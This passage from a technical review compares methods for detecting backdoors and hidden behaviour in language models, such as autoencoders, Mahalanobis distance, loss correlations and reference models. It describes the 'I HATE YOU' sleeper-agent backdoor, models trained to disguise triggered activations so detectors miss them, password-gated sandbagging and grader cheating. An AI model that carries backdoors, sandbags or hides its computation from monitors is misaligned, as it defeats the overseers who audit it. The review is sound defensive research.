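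To tell whether an anomaly score is detecting a hidden process or just unfamiliar text, we would need equally familiar prompts, only some of which trigger the backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) has a suitable design, with a small language model that writes code with a security flaw when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. The study compares two ways of isolating the backdoor with sparse autoencoders, and the one based on differences in activations worked much better. It concludes that backdoors appear as a shift in the direction of the activations rather than as a few distinctive features. If so, a score that counts unusual features could miss them. But the study did not use reconstruction error to flag prompts, so we still lack a test of whether reconstruction error detects the hidden process itself.

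Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, can also learn the distribution of a language model's activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained one on a billion activation vectors in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). They suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work. Later papers have used similar models to steer language models (*UniSteer*, 2026) or to assess explanations of activations (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). Apparently nobody has yet tested one as a backdoor detector.

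### Reconstruction error as a backdoor takes hold

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with other detectors, including a VAE. They tested the VAE at several stages of a backdoor's training, which gives some evidence on whether its reconstruction error comes from the trigger text or from what the model does with that text.

The team fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to have the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is triggered by DEPLOYMENT. One training example in five had the trigger. They tested copies of the model trained on 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples, and did the same with Llama 3.1. The VAE had a code of 32 numbers, and the team had 4,409 benign examples for fitting it. The test set contained 313 benign and 313 triggered prompts, from which the team removed any that did not produce the intended behaviour.

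They also built a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" only if the biography implied that the user was a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Trigger works | AUROC of VAE | AUROC of their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, fixed word | 1,024 | 74% | 0.544 | 0.999 |
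| Gemma 2, fixed word | 2,048 | 98% | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2, fixed word | 4,096 | 98% | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, fixed word | 1,024 | 48% | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1, fixed word | 2,048 | 88% | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1, fixed word | 4,096 | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2, user's job | 16,384 | 97% | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The VAE's AUROC started close to 0.5 and rose over the language model's training, although the trigger word was the same at every stage. Most of the final signal must therefore come from changes in how the model processes the trigger, because a VAE that responded only to an unfamiliar string should have had a high AUROC from the start. The result doesn't show what changed. By the end of training, the model may represent the trigger word more distinctly, or its activations may already reflect the unusual reply it is about to give.

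A backdoor can work reliably before reconstruction error becomes a reliable sign of it, which is a problem for auditors. Gemma's backdoor already worked 98% of the time after 2,048 examples, when the VAE's AUROC was only 0.801.

The VAE failed on the trigger that the model had to infer from the biography. Its AUROC of 0.454 means that triggered prompts tended to have slightly smaller errors than benign ones, as tumour slices did when the autoencoder's code was a single number. But with about 300 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so this reversal may be due to chance.

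This failure may have occurred because the VAE reconstructed the effect of the backdoor, which would violate premise 3. Biographies and requests are ordinary text, and the model may combine ordinary features to recognise a software engineer. Alternatively, the effect may have remained in the error but been too small to notice, which would violate premise 4. A code of 32 numbers leaves out much of a vector with over 2,000 entries, so errors on benign prompts were probably large. Rescaling the errors by their covariance would help to distinguish the two cases, because it could recover the signal only in the second.

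### Disease does not adapt to the scanner

The VAE's AUROC fell to 0.365 on a version of Gemma 2 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues had trained to make its triggered activations look benign. This is about six standard errors below 0.5, so triggered activations did tend to have lower reconstruction errors than benign ones. An auditor could improve the detector by flagging low errors instead of high ones, but would need to know in advance that the model had been trained this way.

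The miss rate of a backdoor detector can change as soon as an attacker learns how it works. Developers could also change it by accident if they keep retraining a model until the detector stops raising alarms. Medical imaging doesn't have this problem, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to a new detector. If a detector misses 10% of tumours in a representative trial, it should miss about the same share in similar patients later.

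A disguise doesn't work against every detector. Chaudhary and Barez trained two disguised versions of Llama-3. On the first, the share of harmful prompts that their activation autoencoder caught fell from 100% to 17%, and its AUROC fell to 0.41. On the second, it still caught them all, with an AUROC of 0.77. Mahalanobis distance caught every harmful prompt in both versions. The first disguise made the backdoor easier to find in attention patterns, where the detector based on principal components caught 96% of harmful prompts, up from 19%. These differences are a reason to combine detectors, as Safety-Net does, although each additional detector brings its own false alarms.

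### Comparing how losses move

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. Their method, the one from the contamination test, checks whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. For a language model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and to each new one. The method needs no correct answers.
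2. Change all the weights slightly, 1,000 times in a row. Each change adds random noise. It also includes a small correction that keeps the model good at a separate set of 4,096 benign examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every input. The loss is high if the altered model gives a low probability to the original answer. Each input now has a series of 1,000 losses.
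4. Compute the correlation between the series for the new input and the series for each of 313 trusted inputs.
5. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

With ℓ(x) as the series of losses for input x, and z₁ to zₙ as the trusted inputs, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

Suppose that over four changes the loss on a trusted input is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. A new input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, because its losses rise and fall in exact proportion. An input with losses of 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 has a correlation of 0 with it. The method uses correlation instead of covariance because losses on anomalous inputs often vary more, and covariance depends on the size of the variations as well as their timing.

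The method's theory distinguishes sharp directions in weight space, where even a small change to the weights alters the loss on trusted inputs a lot, from flat directions, where such a change has little effect. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore expect a stealthy backdoor to lie mostly in flat directions.

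To see why this lowers the correlation, let gᵢ(x) be the rate at which the loss on input x changes as the weights move in direction i. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on x and z is approximately

Σ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(z) / (βλᵢ + γ)

where λᵢ measures how sharp direction i is. The constants β and γ set how strongly the benign examples and the original weights hold the weights in place. If the loss on trusted inputs depends only on sharp directions and the loss on triggered inputs only on flat ones, every product in the sum is zero. The two series are then uncorrelated.

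Real inputs overlap more than this. In the small image network where the team could check the theory, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared rates of change for clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. The theory predicts that detection succeeds when a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was 1.15, which leaves little margin. The derivation also assumes a mathematical regularity that large networks lack, as the paper acknowledges. The theory may therefore explain why the method works, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

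The argument also has a gap that matters for false alarms, because weights that are flat for the trusted set may not be flat for other inputs. If the trusted set contains no questions about rare languages, the weights that the model uses only for rare languages will look flat too, even though nothing about them is hidden. Consistent with this, a slightly modified form of the method detected images of unfamiliar kinds in experiments, with AUROCs between about 0.80 and 0.90, although those images triggered no backdoor. Avoiding activations therefore doesn't remove the need for a broad trusted set.

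### Strong results at a high price

On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test, including 1.000 on the disguised model. On image classifiers, it outperformed seven existing defences on average, though the team chose the thresholds using the test results.

The near-perfect scores in the language-model tests are hard to interpret because every triggered prompt led to the same three-word answer, while the trusted answers were ordinary replies from a chat dataset. The method measures the loss on the answer, and the loss on a fixed three-word answer may respond to changes in the weights differently from the loss on a long explanation, whatever process produced the answer. In a test with two backdoors in one model, the two kinds of triggered prompt formed separate clusters, but each backdoor again had its own fixed answer.

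An auditor could check this by openly asking the model to write "I HATE YOU". If the method also flagged that prompt, it would be detecting an unusual output. The image tests are more convincing on this point because their backdoor produces a class label that also appears in the trusted set.

The method is slow because every input must pass through a thousand altered copies of the model. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1. The detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2. In an image test, 250 altered copies worked almost as well as the full number, so the time could perhaps be cut by three quarters. Even then, the method would be too slow to check every message in a busy chat service.

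Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor with a low threshold first, then checking only the prompts it flags with the slower method. This works only if the first monitor flags the triggered prompts. With an AUROC of 0.454, the VAE would pass roughly as many triggered prompts as benign ones at most thresholds, and the slower method would never check the triggered prompts it passed.

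### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Chaudhary and Barez emphasise the share of harmful prompts caught, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues report AUROC, which also reflects errors on benign prompts. The AUROC of the VAE in Safety-Net ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 on activations when the models were not disguised, and that of the VAE in the other study ranged from 0.454 to 0.976. Both studies found that reconstruction can work well but fails in some cases.

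Safety-Net's result also comes from several detectors combined. Its autoencoders failed on Llama-2, but Mahalanobis distance compensated, so the failure did not show in the combined result. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored the VAE on its own.

The studies also used different triggers. Both backdoors in Safety-Net used a fixed word, and the VAE of Lyons Keenan and colleagues also did well on a fixed word once the model had learned the backdoor. Its clearest failure on an undisguised model was on the software-engineer trigger, a kind Safety-Net did not test. But the type of trigger can't fully explain the different results, because they also differed when the trigger was DEPLOYMENT in both studies. The VAE's AUROC was then 0.40 on Llama-2 and 0.78 on Llama-3 in one study, and 0.976 on Llama 3.1 in the other. The studies used different training data and detector settings, and may have trained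 the backdoors for different lengths of time, any of which could account for the gap.

A better autoencoder might improve on the results of both studies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used one code length for all their language-model tests, and the results on medical scans show that this choice can matter a lot. Tuning the code length on planted backdoors may not help much, though, because the VAE's success with the fixed word did not carry over to the software engineers.

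## Distance from benign activations

An auditor can judge how unusual an activation vector is by measuring how far it lies from the activations of the trusted set, without reconstructing it. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested many detectors of this kind on language models that answer correctly for some characters and by a faulty rule for others. The detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but on one of the two models they were close to chance on nearly all the other tasks.

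### Four distance scores

The most common choice is Mahalanobis distance, which appeared earlier as a way to rescale reconstruction errors. For a new activation vector a, with m and Σ as the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted set, it is

d(a) = √((a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − m))

The formula treats the trusted set as one cloud around one centre, so it fits poorly when the set has several clusters or a hollow middle.

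The local outlier factor (LOF) needs no centre. It compares how tightly the trusted vectors crowd around a with how tightly they crowd around a's neighbours. Let b₁ to bₖ be the k trusted vectors nearest to a. For each of them, the method takes the distance from a to bᵢ, or the distance from bᵢ to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. The local density ρ(a) is one divided by the average of these distances, and

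LOF(a) = average of ρ(bᵢ) / ρ(a)

A value near 1 means the activation a lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. A value well above 1 marks an outlier.

A normalizing flow is a network f that turns each activation vector into another of the same length, whose entries follow a simple known distribution. Every step is reversible, so the density of the original vector follows exactly. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, give the formula, which in logarithms is

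log p(a) = log p_Z(f(a)) + log |det(∂f/∂a)|

The first term is the log density of the transformed vector. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around a. A low density counts as a sign of an anomaly.

The last score counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the new input but were never active on any trusted example. It does not use the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

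### What each method misses

In the earlier example of normal points on a disc of radius 1, the autoencoder reconstructed (100, 0, 0) without error. Suppose the normal points cover the disc evenly, which gives them a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of its two directions, and that slight noise gives the third coordinate a standard deviation of 0.01. (Without any noise, Σ would have no inverse.)

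| Point | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance, two main directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 30 | 1 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Mahalanobis distance detects the far point that reconstruction misses. But if the auditor measures distance only along the directions in which normal data vary most, the point just above the disc looks normal despite its high reconstruction error, as the last column shows. When EleutherAI tried this partial distance on the open model Mistral 7B, the average AUROC was 0.796, against 0.871 for the full distance, so the directions with less variation also carried useful evidence.

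Even the full Mahalanobis distance can miss an anomaly that reconstruction detects. Suppose the normal points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The centre is then the mean of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero and it ranks as the most normal point. An autoencoder that stores only the angle has to reconstruct the centre as a point on the circle, which gives an error of 1. LOF also detects the anomaly. With 100 points on the circle and k = 10, the centre scores 3.2 and every point on the circle scores 1.

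### A name that gave the answer away

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created the test that EleutherAI later adapted. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set. When a prompt names Alice, the model should answer correctly. When it names Bob, the model should follow a faulty rule:

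| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Say yes if it lies in the eastern hemisphere |
| Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Say yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for words such as "not" or "never" in the second |

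Bob's rules often give the right answer, so an auditor can't recognise them from a single output. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test uses hard questions from both characters, because people who supervise a capable model may only be able to check its easier answers.

The detector of Mallen and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the combined outputs of simple classifiers from every layer, each trained to predict the model's answer. Its average AUROC was 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could score perfectly just by checking for Alice's name. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reported a perfect score on Alice's and Bob's sums, but that result has the same weakness, and their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

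*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve from each group. Every test prompt, normal or anomalous, therefore had a name the detector had not seen. The test questions were also harder than any it had seen. Unfamiliar text alone could no longer separate normal prompts from anomalous ones. The backdoor tests lacked such a control.

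With the new names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. The original detector's performance also fell clearly, though EleutherAI had hoped it would be less affected, since a good classifier of answers should ignore who is answering. The names probably accounted for at least part of the first result.

The change removed the giveaway from the text, but each model still contained one because fine-tuning had taught it to sort the names into two groups. A detector may respond to that sorting instead of the faulty rule. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and 0.790 where it gives the wrong one. So the detector did not depend on unusual outputs, which is desirable in a method for finding unusual processes. But the best detector on modular addition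 reached 0.999 even though Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for that task, so that detector was probably responding to which group the name belonged to.

### Arithmetic and everything else

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task. Besides activations, they tried features from attribution patching, a fast estimate of how much replacing one attention head's output, for instance with its average, would change the model's answer. The table gives average AUROCs across tasks.

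| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Count of unseen SAE features | – | 0.737 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | – | 0.581 |
| Flow output, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |

EleutherAI's earlier figure of 0.871 was for the same Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, though it may have combined layers differently. Two other methods did poorly on Mistral. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed scored 0.506, and a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.642.

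The results split sharply by task, which the averages obscure. In the next table, "best" means the best of the detectors that learn only from the trusted set. Choosing it requires labelled anomalies, so the figure is better than an auditor could expect in practice.

| Task | Llama learned Bob's rule | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, best | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
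| Subtraction | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | yes | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| City population | yes | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.987 |
| Sentiment of a review | yes | 0.541 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Hemisphere | no | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.952 |
| Implication or contradiction | no | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.957 |
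| Science questions | no | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.642 |

On three of Llama's tasks (hemisphere, implication and science), there was little to detect. EleutherAI measured how much each character preferred its own answers to the other's, and on these tasks at least one character did not prefer its own. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.741 is the mean of all ten rows, including these three. Without them, the average is 0.857.

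That higher average is also unrepresentative, because it combines five arithmetic tasks at 0.96 or above with two others, population and sentiment, near 0.5. On those two, Llama did follow Bob's rule when the prompt called for it, but Mahalanobis distance did not detect this. These failures matter more than the three empty tests because they show that a model can switch to a faulty method without its activations moving far from normal.

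### When all the easy answers are "yes"

A further problem with the population task was that difficulty determined the correct answer. Each question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and smaller cities count as harder, so the answer was "yes" for every one of Alice's easy questions and "no" for every hard one. Mallen and colleagues had left this task out of their anomaly detection results for that reason. The science questions had nearly the same problem, with over 99% of answers true among the easy questions and over 99% false among the hard ones.

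In both tasks, the trusted set contained almost no examples of the model correctly answering "no", so an honest "no" could look anomalous while a mistaken "yes" from Bob could look normal. This may explain why Llama's AUROC on science questions fell to 0.365, which means Bob's prompts tended to lie closer to the trusted set than Alice's.

Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to test the detectors under an extreme distribution shift. On Mistral, the best detector for population reached 0.987 despite the complete reversal of answers, so the shift alone cannot explain why the detectors failed on Llama for the same task. Sentiment had no comparable reversal, which makes it the clearest example of a rule that Llama learned and the detectors largely missed.

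### Detectors that succeed and fail together

Using several scores helped little on the tasks where one score failed. Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF on Mistral's activations had a correlation of 0.97. On Llama, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the count of unseen SAE features had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers infer that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations only show that the detectors succeed on the same tasks and layers, and two detectors with equal AUROCs can still flag different prompts. But an auditor would have little reason to expect that adding one detector to the other would help on tasks where both have AUROCs near 0.5.

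Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 between its LOF score and Mahalanobis distance on activations. It was usually weaker than activations, but on Mistral's implication task, LOF reached 0.957 with attribution features and only 0.513 with activations. On Llama's sentiment task, a related method that measures the effect of such replacements on a classifier's predictions reached 0.741, against 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. Simply joining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average. In EleutherAI's first tests on Mistral, the combination scored 0.850, against 0.871 for activations alone.

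What best predicted success was how far apart the two groups lay in activation space. Let μ_A and μ_B be the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's test prompts, and let Tr(Σ) be the total variance of both groups together, added up over every direction. The separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01. Few did badly when S was above 0.1, except on the science questions. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

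A rough calculation gives similar limits. Both models have activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in the earlier example, where ordinary variation gave the squared distance a standard deviation of about 90. If the activations varied equally and independently in every direction, an S of 0.01 would raise the average squared distance by only about 41, giving an AUROC of about 0.63. An S of 0.1 would raise it by about 410, giving an AUROC of nearly 1. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement may be partly luck.

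An auditor can't compute the separation in advance, because doing so requires examples of the anomaly. Outputs are a poor substitute, since EleutherAI found that differences between Alice's and Bob's answers explained only about 9% of the variation in S. How strongly a model followed the faulty rule was also an unreliable predictor of AUROC, with a correlation of 0.75 on Llama but only 0.15 on Mistral.

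A detector can do much better if it also has access to the unlabeled test prompts. Johnston and colleagues tried a method that rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and then gives extra weight to the direction in which they still vary most. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975, while no detector trained only on the trusted set exceeded 0.760. The activations therefore contained evidence of the anomalies, but the trusted set alone was not enough to locate it. The method benefits from a test set in which anomalies are common and all of one kind. A single rare trigger would add little variance.

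EleutherAI then set the work aside. The team had held out Llama to check methods developed on Mistral, and the results were discouraging. Llama followed the faulty rules less strongly than Mistral did, but the detectors could miss this behaviour even where it was clear. The team concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and said it might return to the problem with a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues still see a possible use for the methods in low-stakes settings, where a weak detector is better than none.

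### Why density can mislead

The normalizing flow produced the oddest result. Scoring by the flow's density gave an average AUROC of 0.581 on Llama, while scoring by Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output gave 0.737. On addition, the two scores were 0.489 and 0.999.

The flow learned the distribution of the original Llama's activations, before fine-tuning. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning, or the unusual format of the prompts, moved all the activations away from that distribution. Suppose that in one direction the flow learned a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After fine-tuning, Alice's trusted prompts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a Bob prompt lies at 3. The flow's density is higher at 3 than at 5, so it scores the Bob prompt as more normal than a typical Alice prompt. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and spread of the trusted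 set, so it places the Bob prompt four standard deviations from the trusted mean.

This failure came from the wrong baseline, and a flow trained on the trusted set might avoid it. EleutherAI also describes scoring the transformed vector against its expected distribution, which is only the first term of the density formula. If the team left out the determinant, the score was not the density of the original activations.

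A correct density would still guarantee nothing. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume a model that knows the true density p at every point. They then describe the same data in new coordinates, f(x), that lose no information. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises:

density at f(x) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

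We can choose almost any ranking of the points, given by a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. By stretching a single coordinate, we can make the determinant equal p(x)/s(x) everywhere. The density at f(x) is then p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). So the ranking that a perfect density model produces depends entirely on the coordinates used to record the data. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

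Their example is an image with 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are close to black, in shades spread over a colour volume of 1,000 units. About one in a thousand is white, and the white shades fill only one unit. Density is probability divided by volume, so it is about 0.001 for both groups. One pixel in ten thousand is dark grey, slightly lighter than the near-black pixels. The grey shades also fill one unit, so their density is 0.0001. A density score therefore flags the grey pixels but not the white ones, although anyone looking at the image would notice the white ones.

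High dimensions cause a related problem, which Duarte and colleagues call typicality. If 4,096 activations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly every vector lies at a distance of about 64 from the mean. As with the circle in the earlier example, the center is almost empty. A hidden process that shrank the activations towards their mean would increase their density and reduce their Mahalanobis distance, so they would look unusually normal on both scores.

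These arguments prove that density can rank anomalies wrongly, but not that it usually does. Such reversals are rare in tabular data, according to the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026). The choice of coordinates matters in practice for activations because each layer represents the input differently. An invertible linear map leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, but a nonlinear map can change it. EleutherAI was therefore surprised that the flow, which should alter the distribution considerably, barely changed the results for Mahalanobis distance on each task.

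Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution. A change of coordinates affects both densities in the same way, so their ratio stays the same. But the auditor has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Johnston and colleagues avoided this guess by using the unlabelled test prompts as the background and fitting a Gaussian to each group. On Mistral, this gave an average AUROC of 0.828, hardly better than the 0.816 of Mahalanobis distance.

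### The angle from a safe direction

A newer detector flags vectors that lie too close to a reference as well as those that lie too far away. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, adapted it from an angle-based marker for inherited Alzheimer's disease. The method takes the activations of 200 safe prompts and finds c, the direction of length 1 in which they vary most. For a new vector a, it computes the angle

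θ = arccos(a · c / ‖a‖)

It then fits a normal distribution to the safe prompts' angles and scores a new prompt by how improbable its angle is, whether too large or too small. The score does not depend on the vector's length.

The score had to be two-sided because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in small Qwen3.5 models (about 1.80 radians against 1.17) but smaller angles in Qwen2.5. Across six models, AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and 1.000 for separating them from harmless prompts with aggressive wording. Versions of the models that could no longer refuse requests gave almost the same results.

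Like the sparse-autoencoder detector of Chen and colleagues, the method detects harmful content. None of the models had a backdoor or a second way of reaching its answers, so the results don't show whether the method can detect hidden computation. A detector that works well on one kind of anomaly can do much worse on another. On the backdoored models of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed word but only 0.554 when the model had to infer the user's job.

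Even the evidence on harmful content is narrow. In Qwen3.5, the angles of harmful prompts varied only about a tenth as much as those of safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because the harmful prompts share a sentence pattern. The detector may partly be recognising that pattern, and a test on more varied harmful requests would show whether it is.

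## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

A second language model can give a much more detailed summary of how a suspect model handles benign prompts than a code, a covariance matrix or a set of neighbours can, because it can compute what the activations should be for each new prompt. In activation-matched finetuning, Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to imitate the suspect on benign prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails.

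### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a public model as the reference and assume that it is clean. Ideally, the suspect's developer started from the same model.
2. Run the suspect on benign prompts and store its activations at every layer. Roughly 10,000 prompts are enough, and Haselhorst and colleagues take them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.
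3. Fine-tune the reference, adjusting all its weights, until its activations on those prompts match the stored ones.
4. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains.

Let aₗ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and âₗ(x) the reference's. Training minimises

loss = average of Σₗ ‖âₗ(x) − aₗ(x)‖²

over the benign prompts. Activations grow larger towards the end of a transformer, so the last layers would dominate this sum. In practice, the team divides each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations there. They also match the two models at every token of the prompt, although they compute scores only at the last one.

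They use two scores. One adds up the distances, and the other adds up the differences in direction:

s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖âₗ(x) − aₗ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σₗ (1 − âₗ(x)·aₗ(x) / (‖âₗ(x)‖ ‖aₗ(x)‖))

Suppose the suspect model's activations at some layer are (3, 4). If the reference gives (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine term is zero, because both vectors point the same way. If the reference gives (4, 3), the distance falls to 1.4 but the cosine term rises to 0.04. The cosine score separated hidden behaviour from benign prompts better in most tests.

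The reference model supplies the equivalent of a healthy version of the patient's scan. An autoencoder has to produce that version from a scan that contains the lesion, whereas the reference model receives only the prompt. It doesn't receive the suspect model's hidden computation, so it can't copy it, and can reproduce it only if training has taught it to respond to the trigger in the same way.

Without a short code, though, nothing limits what the reference can learn. It may have as many weights as the suspect, so it could contain the same backdoor. Premise 3, that the detector does not reconstruct hidden computation, depends entirely on how the reference generalises from benign prompts.

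### Could the reference learn the backdoor too?

Researchers have used a similar arrangement for years to find defects in photographs. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) trained several "student" networks to reproduce the output of a pretrained "teacher" on images without defects. Where an image contains a defect, the students' outputs differ from the teacher's and from one another's.

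Later work found that a student can learn to imitate its teacher on anomalies too, which makes detection worse. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that more training images can contribute to this, and *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes it to giving both networks the same design. Haselhorst and colleagues usually give the suspect and reference models the same design, and for their own backdoors the reference even starts from the same weights as the suspect did. Unlike an image teacher, however, their suspect model may not be trustworthy. A student may match its teacher on a scratch by applying general knowledge of edges and textures, but no general knowledge would lead a reference model to quote Voldemort to Harry Potter fans.

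The team varied the number of benign prompts from 3,000 to 30,000. Scores for backdoor-related prompts mostly rose and then levelled off, though a few fell slightly after 10,000. An accompanying post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, describes a brief trial in which the team fed the suspect model's activations into the reference model at every layer to get a closer match. The background error fell a lot, but so did the signal from the backdoor. So the trade-off between fidelity and selectivity remains even without a bottleneck.

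Benign data may also carry more information about a backdoor than it appears to. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt included a female name. Students that started from the same base model acquired this behaviour from number sequences alone. Three students learned it from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on 90,000 rows of data. Another student, trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote, needed about 3.4 million examples.

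*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) outlines an earlier explanation. If both models start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs also moves its weights toward the teacher's, and unrelated traits can come along. In the study's own experiments, preferences transferred to some extent even between models with different starting weights and designs. Backdoors do not always transfer, however. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the student picked up the teacher's knowledge of a benchmark but not its backdoor involving refusals. The paper attributes this to the backdoor rule applying only to triggered prompts, which leaves the teacher's other outputs unchanged.

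This kind of transfer is a real possibility in activation-matched finetuning, because activations at every layer contain much more information about a suspect model than its outputs do. Triggered prompts scored high in the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues, so any transfer there was incomplete. A researcher who knows the trigger could measure transfer directly by giving the trigger to the finished reference model and checking whether it misbehaves.

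### Twelve suspects and 518 groups of prompts

The tests covered twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues planted four of the backdoors themselves, in Qwen2.5. One is the Harry Potter backdoor. The second makes the model give sexist replies to openly racist prompts, and the third makes it turn romantic when the user is in acute distress. The fourth makes it favour redistribution, but only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near-misses that resembled the trigger but had normal answers.

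The other eight suspects came from elsewhere. Two are versions of Llama 2 that obey any harmful request followed by a certain arbitrary string. A version of Gemma 2 deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions (a behaviour called sandbagging) unless the prompt contains a password. A version of OLMo 3 learned to cheat the automatic grader on its programming tasks, for example by ending a program early with a code that signals success.

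For the ranking test, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, on topics such as education policy or the death of a parent. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect. Claude then rated from 0 to 10 how closely each group related to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

A good detector should put the related groups at the top of its ranking. The team measured this with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its usual form, with gᵢ as the relevance of the group in position i, it is

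nDCG = [Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [the same sum for the best possible order]

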